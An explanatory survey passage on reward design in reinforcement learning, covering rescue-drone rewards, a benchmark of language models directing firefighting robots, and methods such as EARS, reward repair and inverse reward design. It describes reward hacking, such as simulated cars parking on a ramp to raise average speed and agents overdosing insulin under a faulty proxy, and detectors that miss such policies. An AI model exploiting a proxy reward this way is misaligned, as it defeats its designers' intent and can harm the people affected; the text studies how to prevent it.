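Guo and Lai's reward has no term for harm that the drone might do, such as flying into somebody, or for the time a survivor spends waiting. The speed term may even reward delay. Every step at the economical speed earns 50 points, so 13 such steps are worth as much as the last visit and the completion bonus together. Unless the learner discounts later rewards heavily, a drone could earn more by circling for a while before its last visit. A designer who looked only at the weights might miss this, because the drone collects the 500 points for completing the mission once but the 50 for speed at every step. The trained drone doesn't seem to have delayed much, since its completed missions averaged 107.6 steps, at least 66% fewer than those of the other learning methods in the comparison.

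Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez give human preference a weight of 0.631 when the drone is near the survivor and away from obstacles, and 0.083 when it is far from both. Their reward is equivalent to a linear one with 16 features, each a term that counts in only one of the four situations. Like the feature that multiplied speed by closeness, but more crudely, this lets a drone fly fast over empty ground and slowly beside a person.

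In simulated missions where the survivor reacted to the drone, a drone trained with the new method succeeded 89.1% of the time and collided 6.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% and 11.5% for one trained with a standard learning algorithm. Some of this gain may not come from the weights, because the new method also changed how the learner reuses past experience.

Hand-set reward terms can take several attempts to get right. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative UAVs*, Hickling, Hogan and colleagues (2025) flew two real drones through a mock disaster building and won a NATO-funded competition. A standard reward for getting closer to the goal had not produced a usable controller, so they replaced it with a reward for matching a reference action, which points towards the goal in open space and away from an obstacle when one is near.

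### Civilians before property

A language model that controls a robot can take its priorities from written instructions instead of a reward function. *FireGround* (Zu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works in simulated apartment fires. The instructions put the safety of civilians above property. The robots can put out fires or lead people to a safe area, and the fire usually keeps spreading while the model decides what to do.

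Zu and colleagues score property and people separately. "Property saved" is the share of the damage from an unfought fire that the robots prevent. "Health protected" is the same measure for the civilians' health. "Civilians rescued" is the share who are alive in the safe area at the end. They tested each model three times on each of six fires, with two civilians per fire, so "Civilians rescued" covers 36 outcomes per model.

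The first three results columns are for one robot with full information about the building, and the last three are for four robots that know only what they have observed or heard from each other. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Property saved (one robot) | Health protected | Civilians rescued | Property saved (four robots) | Health protected | Civilians rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
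| GPT-6.1 Terra | 22.2 | 71.0 | 94.4 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 86.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.3 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 41.0 | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8.2 | 61.0 | 86.1 | 27.5 | 48.9 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash S2 | 16.3 | 57.4 | 69.4 | 26.2 | 30.7 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.2 | 41.3 | 72.2 | 30.4 | 44.8 | 55.6 |

With one robot, GPT-6.1 Terra leads on all three measures, so it would come first under any positive weights. Adding civilians to the task reduced the property saved by 9 to 19 points, but models with larger drops did not reliably rescue more people. Claude Haiku 5.5 dropped 19 points and rescued 31 of the 36 civilians, while GPT-6.1 Terra dropped 15 and rescued 34.

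With four robots, the ranking depends on the weights of the two reward terms. GPT-6 Luna scored 1 point higher than GPT-6.1 Terra on property saved and 33 points lower on civilians rescued. A weighted sum of these scores would favour GPT-6 Luna only if a point for property counted more than 33 times as much as a point for rescues. Under instructions that put civilians first, GPT-6.1 Terra clearly did better.

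The models did worse when they worked from camera images, the only condition in which Zu and colleagues also tested people. Three teams of four people rescued 21 of 36 civilians and protected 48.9% of their health. GPT-6.1 Terra rescued 24 but protected only 38.2% of their health, and no other model working from plain images rescued more than 10. A team can do well on rescues and badly on health because a civilian who reaches the safe area alive counts as rescued, however badly hurt. The model would therefore rank above the human teams if rescues were the only reward feature for people, and below them if health were.

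Zu and colleagues ran the GPT and Claude models with reasoning switched off or set to low, so these results don't show the best that current AI could do. More reasoning might lead to better decisions, but it would also give the fire more time to spread.

Separate scores also showed a decline that a single total could have hidden. In one condition, DeepSeek's four robots worked from camera images with labels for the objects in view. When the robots could message each other, the property saved rose from 15.3% to 24.3%, but civilians rescued fell from 9 to 6.

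## Feature lists for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and traffic

A designer listing reward features can more easily overlook the costs of a lockdown or a course of insulin than the danger a fire poses to people and property. Seven of the nine faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues tested in 2022 were for simulators of a pandemic, a diabetes patient and highway traffic. Other researchers have since used the same simulators to test ways of writing a feature list from scratch or repairing a faulty reward.

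### What the faulty rewards left out

In the traffic simulator, an agent drives a few cars among simulated human drivers. People want short commutes, but one proxy reward measures average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one car waits on a ramp. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 28 metres per second. If it stays, the other 20 travel at 30, and the average over all 21 is 28.6. Parking the car therefore earns more reward. Over a stretch of 840 metres, merging gives an average commute of 30 seconds. If the parked car waits 300 seconds, the average rises to 41. In the simulator, small agents merged, while large ones parked on the ramp.

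In the pandemic simulator, the agent can raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions each day, on a scale from 0 to 4. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* gives the true reward for one day as

R = −10C − 0.1(s/4)^1.5 − 0.02|change in s| − 10E

where C is the fraction of the population that is critically ill and s is the level of restrictions. E is the political cost of tightening too early. It applies only on days when the agent raises the level while fewer than 0.5% of people are infected, critically ill or dead, and it grows from 0 to 1 as that share falls to zero. A day of full lockdown costs 0.1, while raising the level by one step when nobody is infected costs 10, as much as 100 days of full lockdown.

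The proxy reward omits E, so it barely penalises tightening restrictions early. Larger agents tightened earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. But they did so before the public could see much sign of an outbreak.

In the insulin simulator, the agent doses a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy reward and treatment cost as the true reward, from the point of view of a patient with little money. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350. Larger agents lowered the health risk further, but they used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive overall.

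Later work on reward repair swaps the two, using cost as the proxy and health risk as the true reward. Apart from a very large penalty for death, the cost reward charges only for insulin and for blood glucose readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre. A reading of 300 adds no cost, although it is more than twice the level that the health formula treats as ideal. An agent can therefore save money by giving too little insulin.

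| Simulator | Fault in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall as agents got larger? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Penalty for illness too small | No |
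| Pandemic | Political cost omitted | Yes, suddenly |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes, gradually |

The sudden drops matter most for testing. A designer who tried the average-speed reward on a small agent would see cars merging normally and have no reason to expect trouble from a larger one. Comparing the proxy and true rewards on sample runs might not help either, because they were strongly correlated in most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked.

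They also tested detectors meant to catch bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one fault.

### Two language models write the features

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) presents EARS, or Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification. The method aims to avoid such gaps by having language models reason about the objectives before anyone trains an agent. It starts from a short description of the task and a list, written as code, of what the simulator can observe.

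Two language models, both Gemini 3 Pro, follow a fixed series of prompts, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. The stakeholder first suggests objectives that people might have. The two models then discard any that can't be measured from the observations and write each remaining objective as a short Python function. This resembles the interviews in Shi and Knox's framework, except that a model answers in place of the people concerned.

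The pandemic simulator has 312 observations, and the models condense them into a handful of features, such as the fraction of people who are critically ill, the level of restrictions and hospital capacity. Nobody sets the number of features in advance. The models discard anything that can't be measured from the observations, so the list can leave out a harm even if the stakeholder thought of it.

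The models also estimate the range of each feature. If the daily restriction level can be anywhere from 0 to 4, its total over 192 days lies between 0 and 768. EARS then generates imaginary runs by drawing a random total for each feature from its range, and collects preferences between pairs of them. For example, one run might have a long, strict lockdown and few critical cases, while the other has looser rules and more critical cases. No agent has to act in the world to produce these runs, which is useful when a bad policy could injure a patient. Some of the runs are physically impossible, but comparing them still gives information about the weights.

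### Choosing which imagined runs to compare

The two runs in each question differ in at most two features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expected this limit to make the questions easier to answer, but they didn't test it. With this limit, each question is about a single trade-off, such as how many days of lockdown are worth a given reduction in illness.

EARS picks the candidate pair of runs whose answer is most uncertain. If the answers contain no errors, it scores each pair by finding the smallest and largest difference in reward between the two runs across all sets of weights that fit the answers so far. If the smallest is negative and the largest is positive, different sets of weights favour different runs, and the score is the distance between the two extremes. If every set of weights favours the same run, the score is zero.

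For example, let a "percent-day" be 1% of the population being critically ill for one day, and let avoiding one be worth between 0.5 and 2 days of full lockdown. Each row below compares a stricter policy with a looser one.

| Percent-days avoided | Extra days of lockdown | Lowest net gain | Highest net gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | −6 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 20 | −16 | −4 | 0 |
| 80 | 100 | −60 | 60 | 120 |
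| 80 | 155 | −115 | 5 | 120 |

The rule correctly rejects the question about 8 percent-days and 20 days of lockdown, because the answer is already known. But it scores the question about 80 and 100 ten times as high as the one about 8 and 10, although both test whether the exchange rate is above 1.25. It also gives the last question, which tests whether the rate is above 1.94, the same score as the one before it, although a "no" would rule out almost nothing. So the rule favours questions with large stakes and, unlike a method that halves the remaining weights each time, may choose some questions that provide very little information.

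When the answers may contain errors, EARS trains ten small reward models on them and picks the pair on which the models' predicted probabilities vary most. Either way, the final reward is a weighted sum of the features.

### Scoring a reward by how it ranks runs

To judge the result, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced. It measures how well a reward's ranking of runs agrees with a person's. Let P be the number of pairs of runs that the two rank the same way and Q the number that they rank in opposite ways. X counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y those that are tied only for the person. The coefficient is

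(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

It is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement. Without ties, it is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly.

Their example is a car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, but most people would rather the car stayed parked. The reward ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Correcting the last pair requires a crash penalty of more than 90. The coefficient weights all six pairs equally, even though the one misranked pair means that an agent with this reward would choose a 10% risk of crashing over staying parked.

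A low score can also point to a missing feature. In the damaged building, someone may prefer the clean 7-step route to the 4-step route that breaks a gas line, and also prefer the shorter of two clean routes. Without a gas-line feature, any nonzero weight on steps gets one of these preferences right and the other wrong, for a score of 0. The missing feature lowers the score only if the sample includes a route that breaks a gas line, so Muslimani and colleagues advise collecting runs with visibly different behaviour. In their small grid world, 12 such runs gave nearly the same scores as 1,200.

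The coefficient seems to help people choose rewards. In a study with 11 practitioners, participants choosing between two rewards picked the one that trained better agents 93% of the time when they saw the coefficient and 65% when they didn't. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) then asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on rewards from the six who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The spread in the second group implies that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

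Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average. The 2026 paper therefore also trains rewards to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly. But the paper assumes that the eight features are sufficient, so it tests only how people choose weights.

### How well the written features worked

In the most realistic test of EARS, a language model answers the questions using a description of what people want, like one a careful official or doctor might write. In the alternative, direct prompting, a model reads the same description and writes the whole reward function at once. The table shows each method's alignment coefficient, averaged over three attempts.

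| True reward | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, without political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Insulin, health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin, treatment cost | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic, with speed, following distance and smoothness | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Traffic, average speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The largest gain was on health risk, where EARS ranked more than nine in ten pairs correctly and direct prompting fewer than two in three. But EARS did no better than chance on the traffic reward that combines several concerns. A more detailed description, which a model wrote from the code of the true reward, raised EARS only to 0.20 and left direct prompting at 0.17. With the same kind of description, direct prompting scored 1.00 on average speed and EARS 0.97, so the more elaborate method adds nothing when the true reward is a single measurement.

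The pandemic reward with political cost was also difficult. EARS reached only 0.32 even with the detailed description, which stated the exchange rates between the penalties. It reached 0.73 when the answers to 2,000 questions came from the true reward instead. This suggests that the features could express most of what mattered and that the language model's answers were a bigger problem than the features. Like the danger of driving fast near people, the political cost needs a feature that combines two conditions, a rise in restrictions and a low infection rate.

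The score of 0.73 is probably too high, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured alignment on the same 500 runs they had used to fit a stand-in for the true reward. They needed the stand-in because the true reward can't be applied directly to an imagined run.

In an appendix, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues test whether the short list matters by drawing imagined runs from the simulator's raw observations instead of the written features. With 2,000 answers in both cases, alignment fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on health risk and from 0.71 to 0.07 on treatment cost. On the pandemic reward without political cost, it fell from 0.94 to about 0. They explain that many raw observations have nothing to do with anyone's objectives. The learner is uncertain about the weights of these observations, so the query rule keeps selecting questions about them. A short list leaves these observations out, so no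 questions are wasted on them.

No human labelled a preference in any of these experiments. The paper leaves open whether people can reason sensibly about runs described only by a list of totals, some of them impossible. It also trains no agents on the rewards that EARS produces. The 500 runs used for scoring came from agents learning the true reward. Such agents have little incentive to find the tricks that a faulty reward encourages. For example, if none of them parks on the ramp for long, a reward for average speed could score well in the test and still lead a new agent to park there.

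### Correcting the reward after the agent misbehaves

A designer who already has a faulty reward could keep it and learn only what is wrong with it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill first released in October 2025, does this by adding a correction:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

Here g is a neural network that assigns a number to each step of a run. It starts at zero. In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and collects runs from that agent and from a reference policy, which can be mediocre. A judge compares every agent run with every reference run, and the method fits g to all the comparisons so far. For the pandemic, the reference policy imitates measures that governments took.

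Many different corrections would fit the same answers. Suppose the proxy gives 28.6 to a run in which a car parks on the ramp and 28 to one in which it merges, and the judge prefers merging. The network could raise the score for merging by more than 0.6 or lower the score for parking by that much. The method adds two penalties to steer this choice:

- If the original proxy ranked a pair correctly, a penalty keeps g close to zero on both runs.
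- If the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, a penalty keeps g close to zero on the preferred run, so the correction falls mainly on the other one.

In the traffic example, the method therefore lowers the score for parking rather than raising the score of the better run. The better run often comes from the reference policy, so raising its score would teach the agent to copy a mediocre driver. When the researchers removed the two penalties in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, the robot copied the reference policy in this way. It learned to visit the few tomatoes that the policy watered and ignored the rest.

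Each round uses 19 runs from each side for traffic, 39 for insulin and 79 for the pandemic, which makes 361, 1,521 and 6,241 pairs to compare. At 30 seconds per pair, a person would need about 3 hours for one round of traffic and 52 hours for one round of the pandemic. For insulin, each item is nearly a week of readings, so 30 seconds is optimistic. The experiments used answers computed from the true reward, with some random errors, instead of a person's.

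Under these conditions, agents trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy in all three simulators and the tomato world. The researchers compared the method with learning a reward from preferences alone and with other ways of correcting the proxy. Over nine repetitions, the method did significantly better than every alternative in at least one round in every environment except traffic, and no alternative significantly outperformed it after the first round of questions. A single round of 361 comparisons was enough to effectively repair a traffic reward that had no term for speed. Using an untrained reference policy made little difference.

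The method needs a proxy that contains some information about the task. When the researchers started from a random reward in the tomato world, the method didn't recover good behaviour. Performance there also fell when they doubled the noise in the judge's answers, so that a pair previously ranked correctly 90% of the time was ranked correctly only 75% of the time. In the insulin simulator, agents that trained on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair eventually got worse, which suggests that they found new faults in it.

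The paper proves that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy, provided that the answers contain no errors and some other conditions hold. The agent may still miss the best policy. Suppose a rescue robot takes a clean 9-step route and the reference policy takes a 12-step one. The judge prefers the 9-step route and the proxy also ranks it higher, so the method makes no correction. If the proxy wrongly penalises a safe 7-step route through a courtyard, the robot may never try it.

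### Rebuilding the list or repairing the reward

When the list is missing a feature, the two methods differ mainly in what the judge sees. An EARS question gives only feature totals, so the answers can't reveal that the list has no feature for tightening restrictions too early. In the repair method, the judge compares whole runs and can object to anything in them. The network can then penalise what the judge objected to, as long as the simulator's observations include it.

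The repair method's drawback is that an agent has to misbehave first. That does no harm in a simulator, but a hospital couldn't let a faulty policy underdose patients so that doctors could compare the results. The judge also has to notice the problem. A person comparing two 192-day records might miss the one day when restrictions rose too soon, which a program that computes the political cost would always count.

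The results also differ in how easily people can check them. EARS produces a few named features with one weight each, so a health official could see that political cost was missing. In the pandemic and insulin simulators, the correction is a network with more than a million adjustable numbers, so it may fix the agent's behaviour without showing what the original reward left out.

A designer with a good simulator could use both by writing a feature list, training an agent on it and then comparing the agent's runs. If the correction is strongly negative on days when restrictions rise and few people are infected, the designer can add a feature that counts those days and fit its weight with a few more questions.

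## A robot that meets terrain its designer forgot

Comparing runs in a simulator can expose a missing feature only if the harm occurs in the simulator. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied a harm that first appears after the designer has finished. In their example, an engineer called Alice expects her robot to cross lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot behaves well on her maps. But when it meets lava, which Alice never thought about, it may drive in because her reward has no penalty for lava.

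The proposed remedy is for the robot to treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, not as the definition of it. That evidence covers only the situations she tested. If rewards with and without a lava penalty lead to the same behaviour on all her maps, her choice between them gives no information about lava.

### The written reward as evidence

Let **w̃** be the weights Alice writes and **w*** the true weights. A robot that plans with **w̃** on her training map M collects certain feature totals on average, written φ̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if the resulting behaviour scores well under the true weights:

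P(**w̃** | **w***, M) ∝ exp(β **w***·φ̃)

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some candidate **w** is the true set of weights:

P(**w** | **w̃**, M) ∝ P(**w**) × exp(β **w**·φ̃) / Z(**w**)

P(**w**) is the prior, the robot's belief before Alice wrote anything. Z(**w**) is the sum of exp(β **w**·φ) over all the proxies she could have written, where φ is the feature totals each would have produced on the training map. Without dividing by Z(**w**), weights that give every route a high reward would look likely.

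The training map has no lava, so the lava total is 0 for every possible proxy. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by 0 in the numerator and in every term of Z. It drops out of both, so only the prior determines the weight's value.

For example, a training map might have two routes to the target, one with 6 dirt cells and one with 2 dirt and 2 grass cells. Dirt has a weight of −1. The robot considers weights of −1 or −3 for grass and −10 or +10 for lava, with all four combinations equally likely at first. Alice's proxy sends the robot along the dirt route. The table assumes that β is 1 and that half of the proxies she could have written lead to each route. It leaves out the reward for the target, which both routes earn.

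| Grass weight | Lava weight | True reward, dirt route | True reward, grass route | Chance that Alice's proxy leads to the dirt route | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −10 | −6 | −8 | 88% | 44% |
| −3 | +10 | −6 | −8 | 88% | 44% |
| −1 | −10 | −6 | −4 | 12% | 6% |
| −1 | +10 | −6 | −4 | 12% | 6% |

Alice's proxy raises the belief in a grass weight of −3 from 50% to 88%. The two lava weights stay at 50% each.

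Computing Z exactly is rarely feasible, because it means solving a planning problem for every proxy Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first samples a limited number of proxies, and the second replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. In the second, the robot works out how it would behave on the training map under Alice's reward, then proceeds as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour.

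Both versions assume that Alice's proxy works well on her own maps. If the robot broke a gas line on one of those maps without Alice noticing, the formula would count this as evidence that she doesn't mind. The method's protection against harms that were absent from the tests doesn't extend to harms that the designer overlooked in them.

### Planning for the worst plausible weights

On a new map, the robot can reach the target over 3 dirt cells and 1 lava cell, or over 8 dirt cells.

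| Route | Reward if lava is −10 | Reward if lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dirt, 1 lava | −13 | 7 | −3 | −13 |
| 8 dirt | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes Alice's proxy literally gives lava a weight of 0 and crosses it, for −3 instead of −8. A robot that maximises the average reward does the same, because −10 and +10 average to 0. Planning for the average reward is equivalent to planning with the average weights, so it throws away the uncertainty that the robot has just computed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weightings from the robot's beliefs and choose the trajectory whose lowest reward is highest:

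best trajectory = argmax over ξ of ( min over sampled **w** of **w**·φ(ξ) )

The lava route could score as low as −13 and the dirt route always scores −8, so the robot goes round.

This caution depends on the prior. If the robot had considered only −2 and +2 for lava, the short route would have scored −5 at worst, and the robot would have crossed the lava. The designer doesn't have to think of lava, but whoever chooses the prior has to allow for unknown terrain being much worse than dirt.

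The robot can also take the minimum separately at each step, which is more cautious because it can then assume a different weighting in every cell. In a preliminary comparison, this version was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of samples is limited. A minimum over the whole trajectory needs a single sample that assigns low reward to every kind of terrain, while the step-by-step version needs only one such sample for each kind.

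### Lavaland with and without a lava feature

They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell with the share for a robot that took the proxy literally.

| Version | What the designer's proxy uses | Result for inverse reward design |
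|---|---|---|
| Indicators | One feature per terrain, including lava | Reliably avoids lava |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell | Much the same pattern as with indicators |
| Classifier | The labels "dirt", "grass" and "target" | Enters lava more often, as does the literal robot |

In the first version, the lava feature exists but is always 0 in training. A variant tests reward hacking with two sensors that agree about every terrain in training. On the test map, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. The training maps give no evidence about which sensor the weights should rely on, so worst-case planning sends the robot to a target that both sensors recognise.

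A designer who forgot about lava is unlikely to have built a feature for it, so the other two versions are more realistic. The robot observes each cell as 50 numbers, which vary randomly around an average that depends on the terrain. Alice wants a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation version, she uses linear regression on 1,000 sample cells to predict these rewards from the 50 numbers, which gives each number a weight. In the classifier version, she trains a program to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigns each label its reward.

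Raw observations work because Alice's maps leave most of the 50 weights undetermined. The average readings for dirt, grass and target are three points in a 50-dimensional space, so they lie in a plane. Her maps therefore show how the reward changes along two directions and reveal little about the other 48. Lava probably differs from the familiar terrains along some of those 48, so the plausible weightings give it different rewards, and its worst-case reward is low.

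The classifier causes trouble for both robots. It has no label for lava, so it gives lava one of the other three labels. On a map of 100 cells, 5% lava is five cells. If each has a one-in-three chance of being labelled "target", the chance that at least one is labelled that way is 87%, and a literal robot may then head for that cell to collect +1. Inference is also harder for inverse reward design. Alice's reward produced behaviour from labels, but the robot has to explain that behaviour with a reward that is linear in the raw numbers, and the labels are not a linear function of those numbers. The robot must therefore find weights that roughly reproduce the behaviour and also work out how uncertain those weights are. With raw observations, the proxy is already linear, so finding the weights is easy.

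### The price of caution

Worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the unfamiliar cell in the example held gold worth +10, the robot would still take the dirt route and score −8 instead of 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. More recent methods, such as those from Merker and colleagues and from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), involve asking people about uncertain weights.

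The plan also depends on where each feature's zero is set. Suppose the lava feature is the number of lava cells minus one, so that it is 0 on the short route and −1 on the long one. This doesn't change the difference in reward between the routes under any weighting. But the short route now always scores −3, while the long one scores 2 if the lava weight is −10 and −18 if it is +10. The long route therefore has the worse worst case, so the robot drives through the lava.

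Rewards therefore need a reference point before a robot can compare worst cases. Setting the reward of the starting state to zero makes the robot stay put when it is very uncertain. Setting the reward of the average feature totals from training to zero makes it try to reproduce those totals. A third option scores each trajectory relative to all the others available on the map. The second option worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

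The features must also be able to express the true reward. If the robot recorded only each cell's red, green and blue values, a linear reward might fail to separate lava from safe ground. If lava's colour lies exactly halfway between those of dirt and the target, every linear reward gives lava the average of the dirt and target rewards, which is 0.55 with Alice's values. Weightings that match on dirt and the target then match on lava too, so the robot has no uncertainty about lava to make it cautious.

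No human designer took part in these experiments, and the model treats a designer's errors as random. A designer who makes the same mistake in every reward would break that assumption.

### A separate reward for each environment

People did write the rewards in a follow-up by Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Designers usually look for one set of weights that works in every test environment, and a change that fixes one environment often spoils another. In independent reward design, they write a separate reward for each environment. The robot treats each one as evidence about the same true weights, and multiplies the probabilities:

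P(**w** | all proxies) ∝ P(**w**) × P(proxy 1 | **w**, M₁) × P(proxy 2 | **w**, M₂) × …

For the gas line, w has to be above 3 in a building with both routes open, so a designer might write 50. It has to be below 6 in a second building, where debris blocks the clean route, so the designer might write 1. Neither number works in both buildings, but together they narrow down the true weight. With the same assumptions as for Alice's proxy, and equal belief in three values at first, the result is:

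| True w | Chance of a proxy that spares the gas line in building 1 | Chance of a proxy that leads to a rescue in building 2 | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 99% | 15% |
| 4.5 | 82% | 82% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 2% | 2% |

The average of these beliefs is about 4.1, which works in both buildings.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants adjusted the weights with sliders until the robot followed a path they had been shown. Writing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average, and participants found it easier. In new environments, the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward.

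The benefit depends on how many features each environment contains. With five terrain types, separate rewards did better than a joint reward when each environment had three or four of them, and about as well when each had two or all five. Designing separate rewards for environments with all five is as much work as designing a joint reward, because the designer has to balance every weight in every environment, while the trade-offs between only two are trivial with either method. The number of environments mattered less. Separate rewards led to lower regret across sets of three to nine environments, but saved a significant amount of time only with five environments.

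Participants saw the desired path in advance, whereas a real designer has to work it out. The robot planned with the average weights, so it had no special protection against lava. A terrain that is missing from every environment keeps its prior weight no matter how many rewards the designer writes.

### Mud that no demonstration crossed

Demonstrations have the same gap as Alice's maps. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated off-road vehicle on drives that stayed almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with some grass and no mud. They then sent it through a village with all three. A standard learner gave asphalt a weight of 0.57, grass −0.30 and mud 0. The weight for mud stayed at its starting value because no data changed it, so the vehicle preferred mud to grass.

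Their method considers four weights for each terrain, −2, −1, 0 and 1, which makes 64 combinations, and computes the probability of each combination from the demonstrations. It then measures uncertainty about each terrain's weight by entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all values are equally likely. If the entropy reaches a threshold, the terrain gets the lowest possible weight. Otherwise it gets the average. The vehicle therefore has a single set of weights before it sets off, whereas the Lavaland robot must consider many weightings while it plans.

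Ellis and colleagues ran each learner five times on three test routes. One version started with almost no preference among the weights, and the other with prior information about the terrains.

| Test route | Measure | Uninformed prior | Informed prior | Standard learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share of the path in mud | 20.9% | 6.2% | 31.2% |
| | Path length | 336 | 343 | 327 |
| 2 | Share of the path in mud | 0% | 0% | 17.2% |
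| | Path length | 436 | 431 | 267 |
| 3 | Share of the path in mud | 0% | 0% | 89.9% |
| | Path length | 455 | 493 | 465 |

Both versions spent less time in mud on every route, although avoiding it made the second route more than 60% longer. The cautious rule did not affect this, because the entropy for mud was below the 0.99 threshold with both the uninformed prior (0.981) and the informed one (0.797). Mud therefore received its average weight in both cases (−0.69 and −1.25). The experiment supports averaging over the plausible weights, but it did not test the rule for very uncertain terrain.

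A lower threshold could also have caused problems. Grass had an entropy of 0.974 with the uninformed prior, almost as high as mud, because the driver had mostly avoided it. With a threshold of 0.95, both terrains would have received −2. Entropy alone can't distinguish terrain the driver avoided from terrain the driver never saw. The method also needs a feature for mud, so somebody must have thought of mud in advance.

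More recent off-road systems no longer need a named feature for each terrain. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle that maps the 100 metres square around it, using image features from a large pretrained vision network. A second network fills in the parts of the map that the sensors can't see and learns a range of possible costs for each patch of ground from recordings of expert driving. On real hardware, filling in the map and adjusting for risk together reduced navigation errors by 80% and increased driving speed by 5%. *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025) describes a system that lets a user correct the costs on the spot by supplying pairs of terrain pictures and stating how strongly they prefer one to the other.

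Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have reduced the computation that held back inverse reward design. Finding the best behaviour for a given reward requires planning, but the reverse is a single subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average over next states s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′))

Q(s, a) is a Q-function like those in the vat worlds, and γ is the discount per step. The method learns a probability distribution over Q and derives the uncertainty about the reward from it, without planning for each candidate reward. It is the first method of its kind to learn from raw pixels, and Bajgar and colleagues tested it on tasks that included highway driving and two Atari games. But they train the uncertainty estimates only where they have data, and they recommend adding states that the expert never visited. A robot trained only on expert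 drives might therefore be wrongly confident about the reward for lava.

### Attributes that the reward leaves out altogether

Lava was absent while Alice was testing, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers attributes that are present from the start but missing from the reward. As the first section explained, every omitted attribute in that model ends at its lowest possible value if the reward never changes and the optimisation converges.

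If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the loss is unlimited exactly when, for every level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition, given some further assumptions about the utility and the resource. By diminishing returns, they mean that an attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, falls towards zero as the attribute rises.

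An incomplete reward can still help for a while. In the recommender example, suppose revenue and engagement quality each start at 1, and diversity and community well-being each start at 7, for a total of 16. An agent rewarded only for revenue and engagement quality first raises the total to 20, when all four reach 5. The total then falls to about 14.

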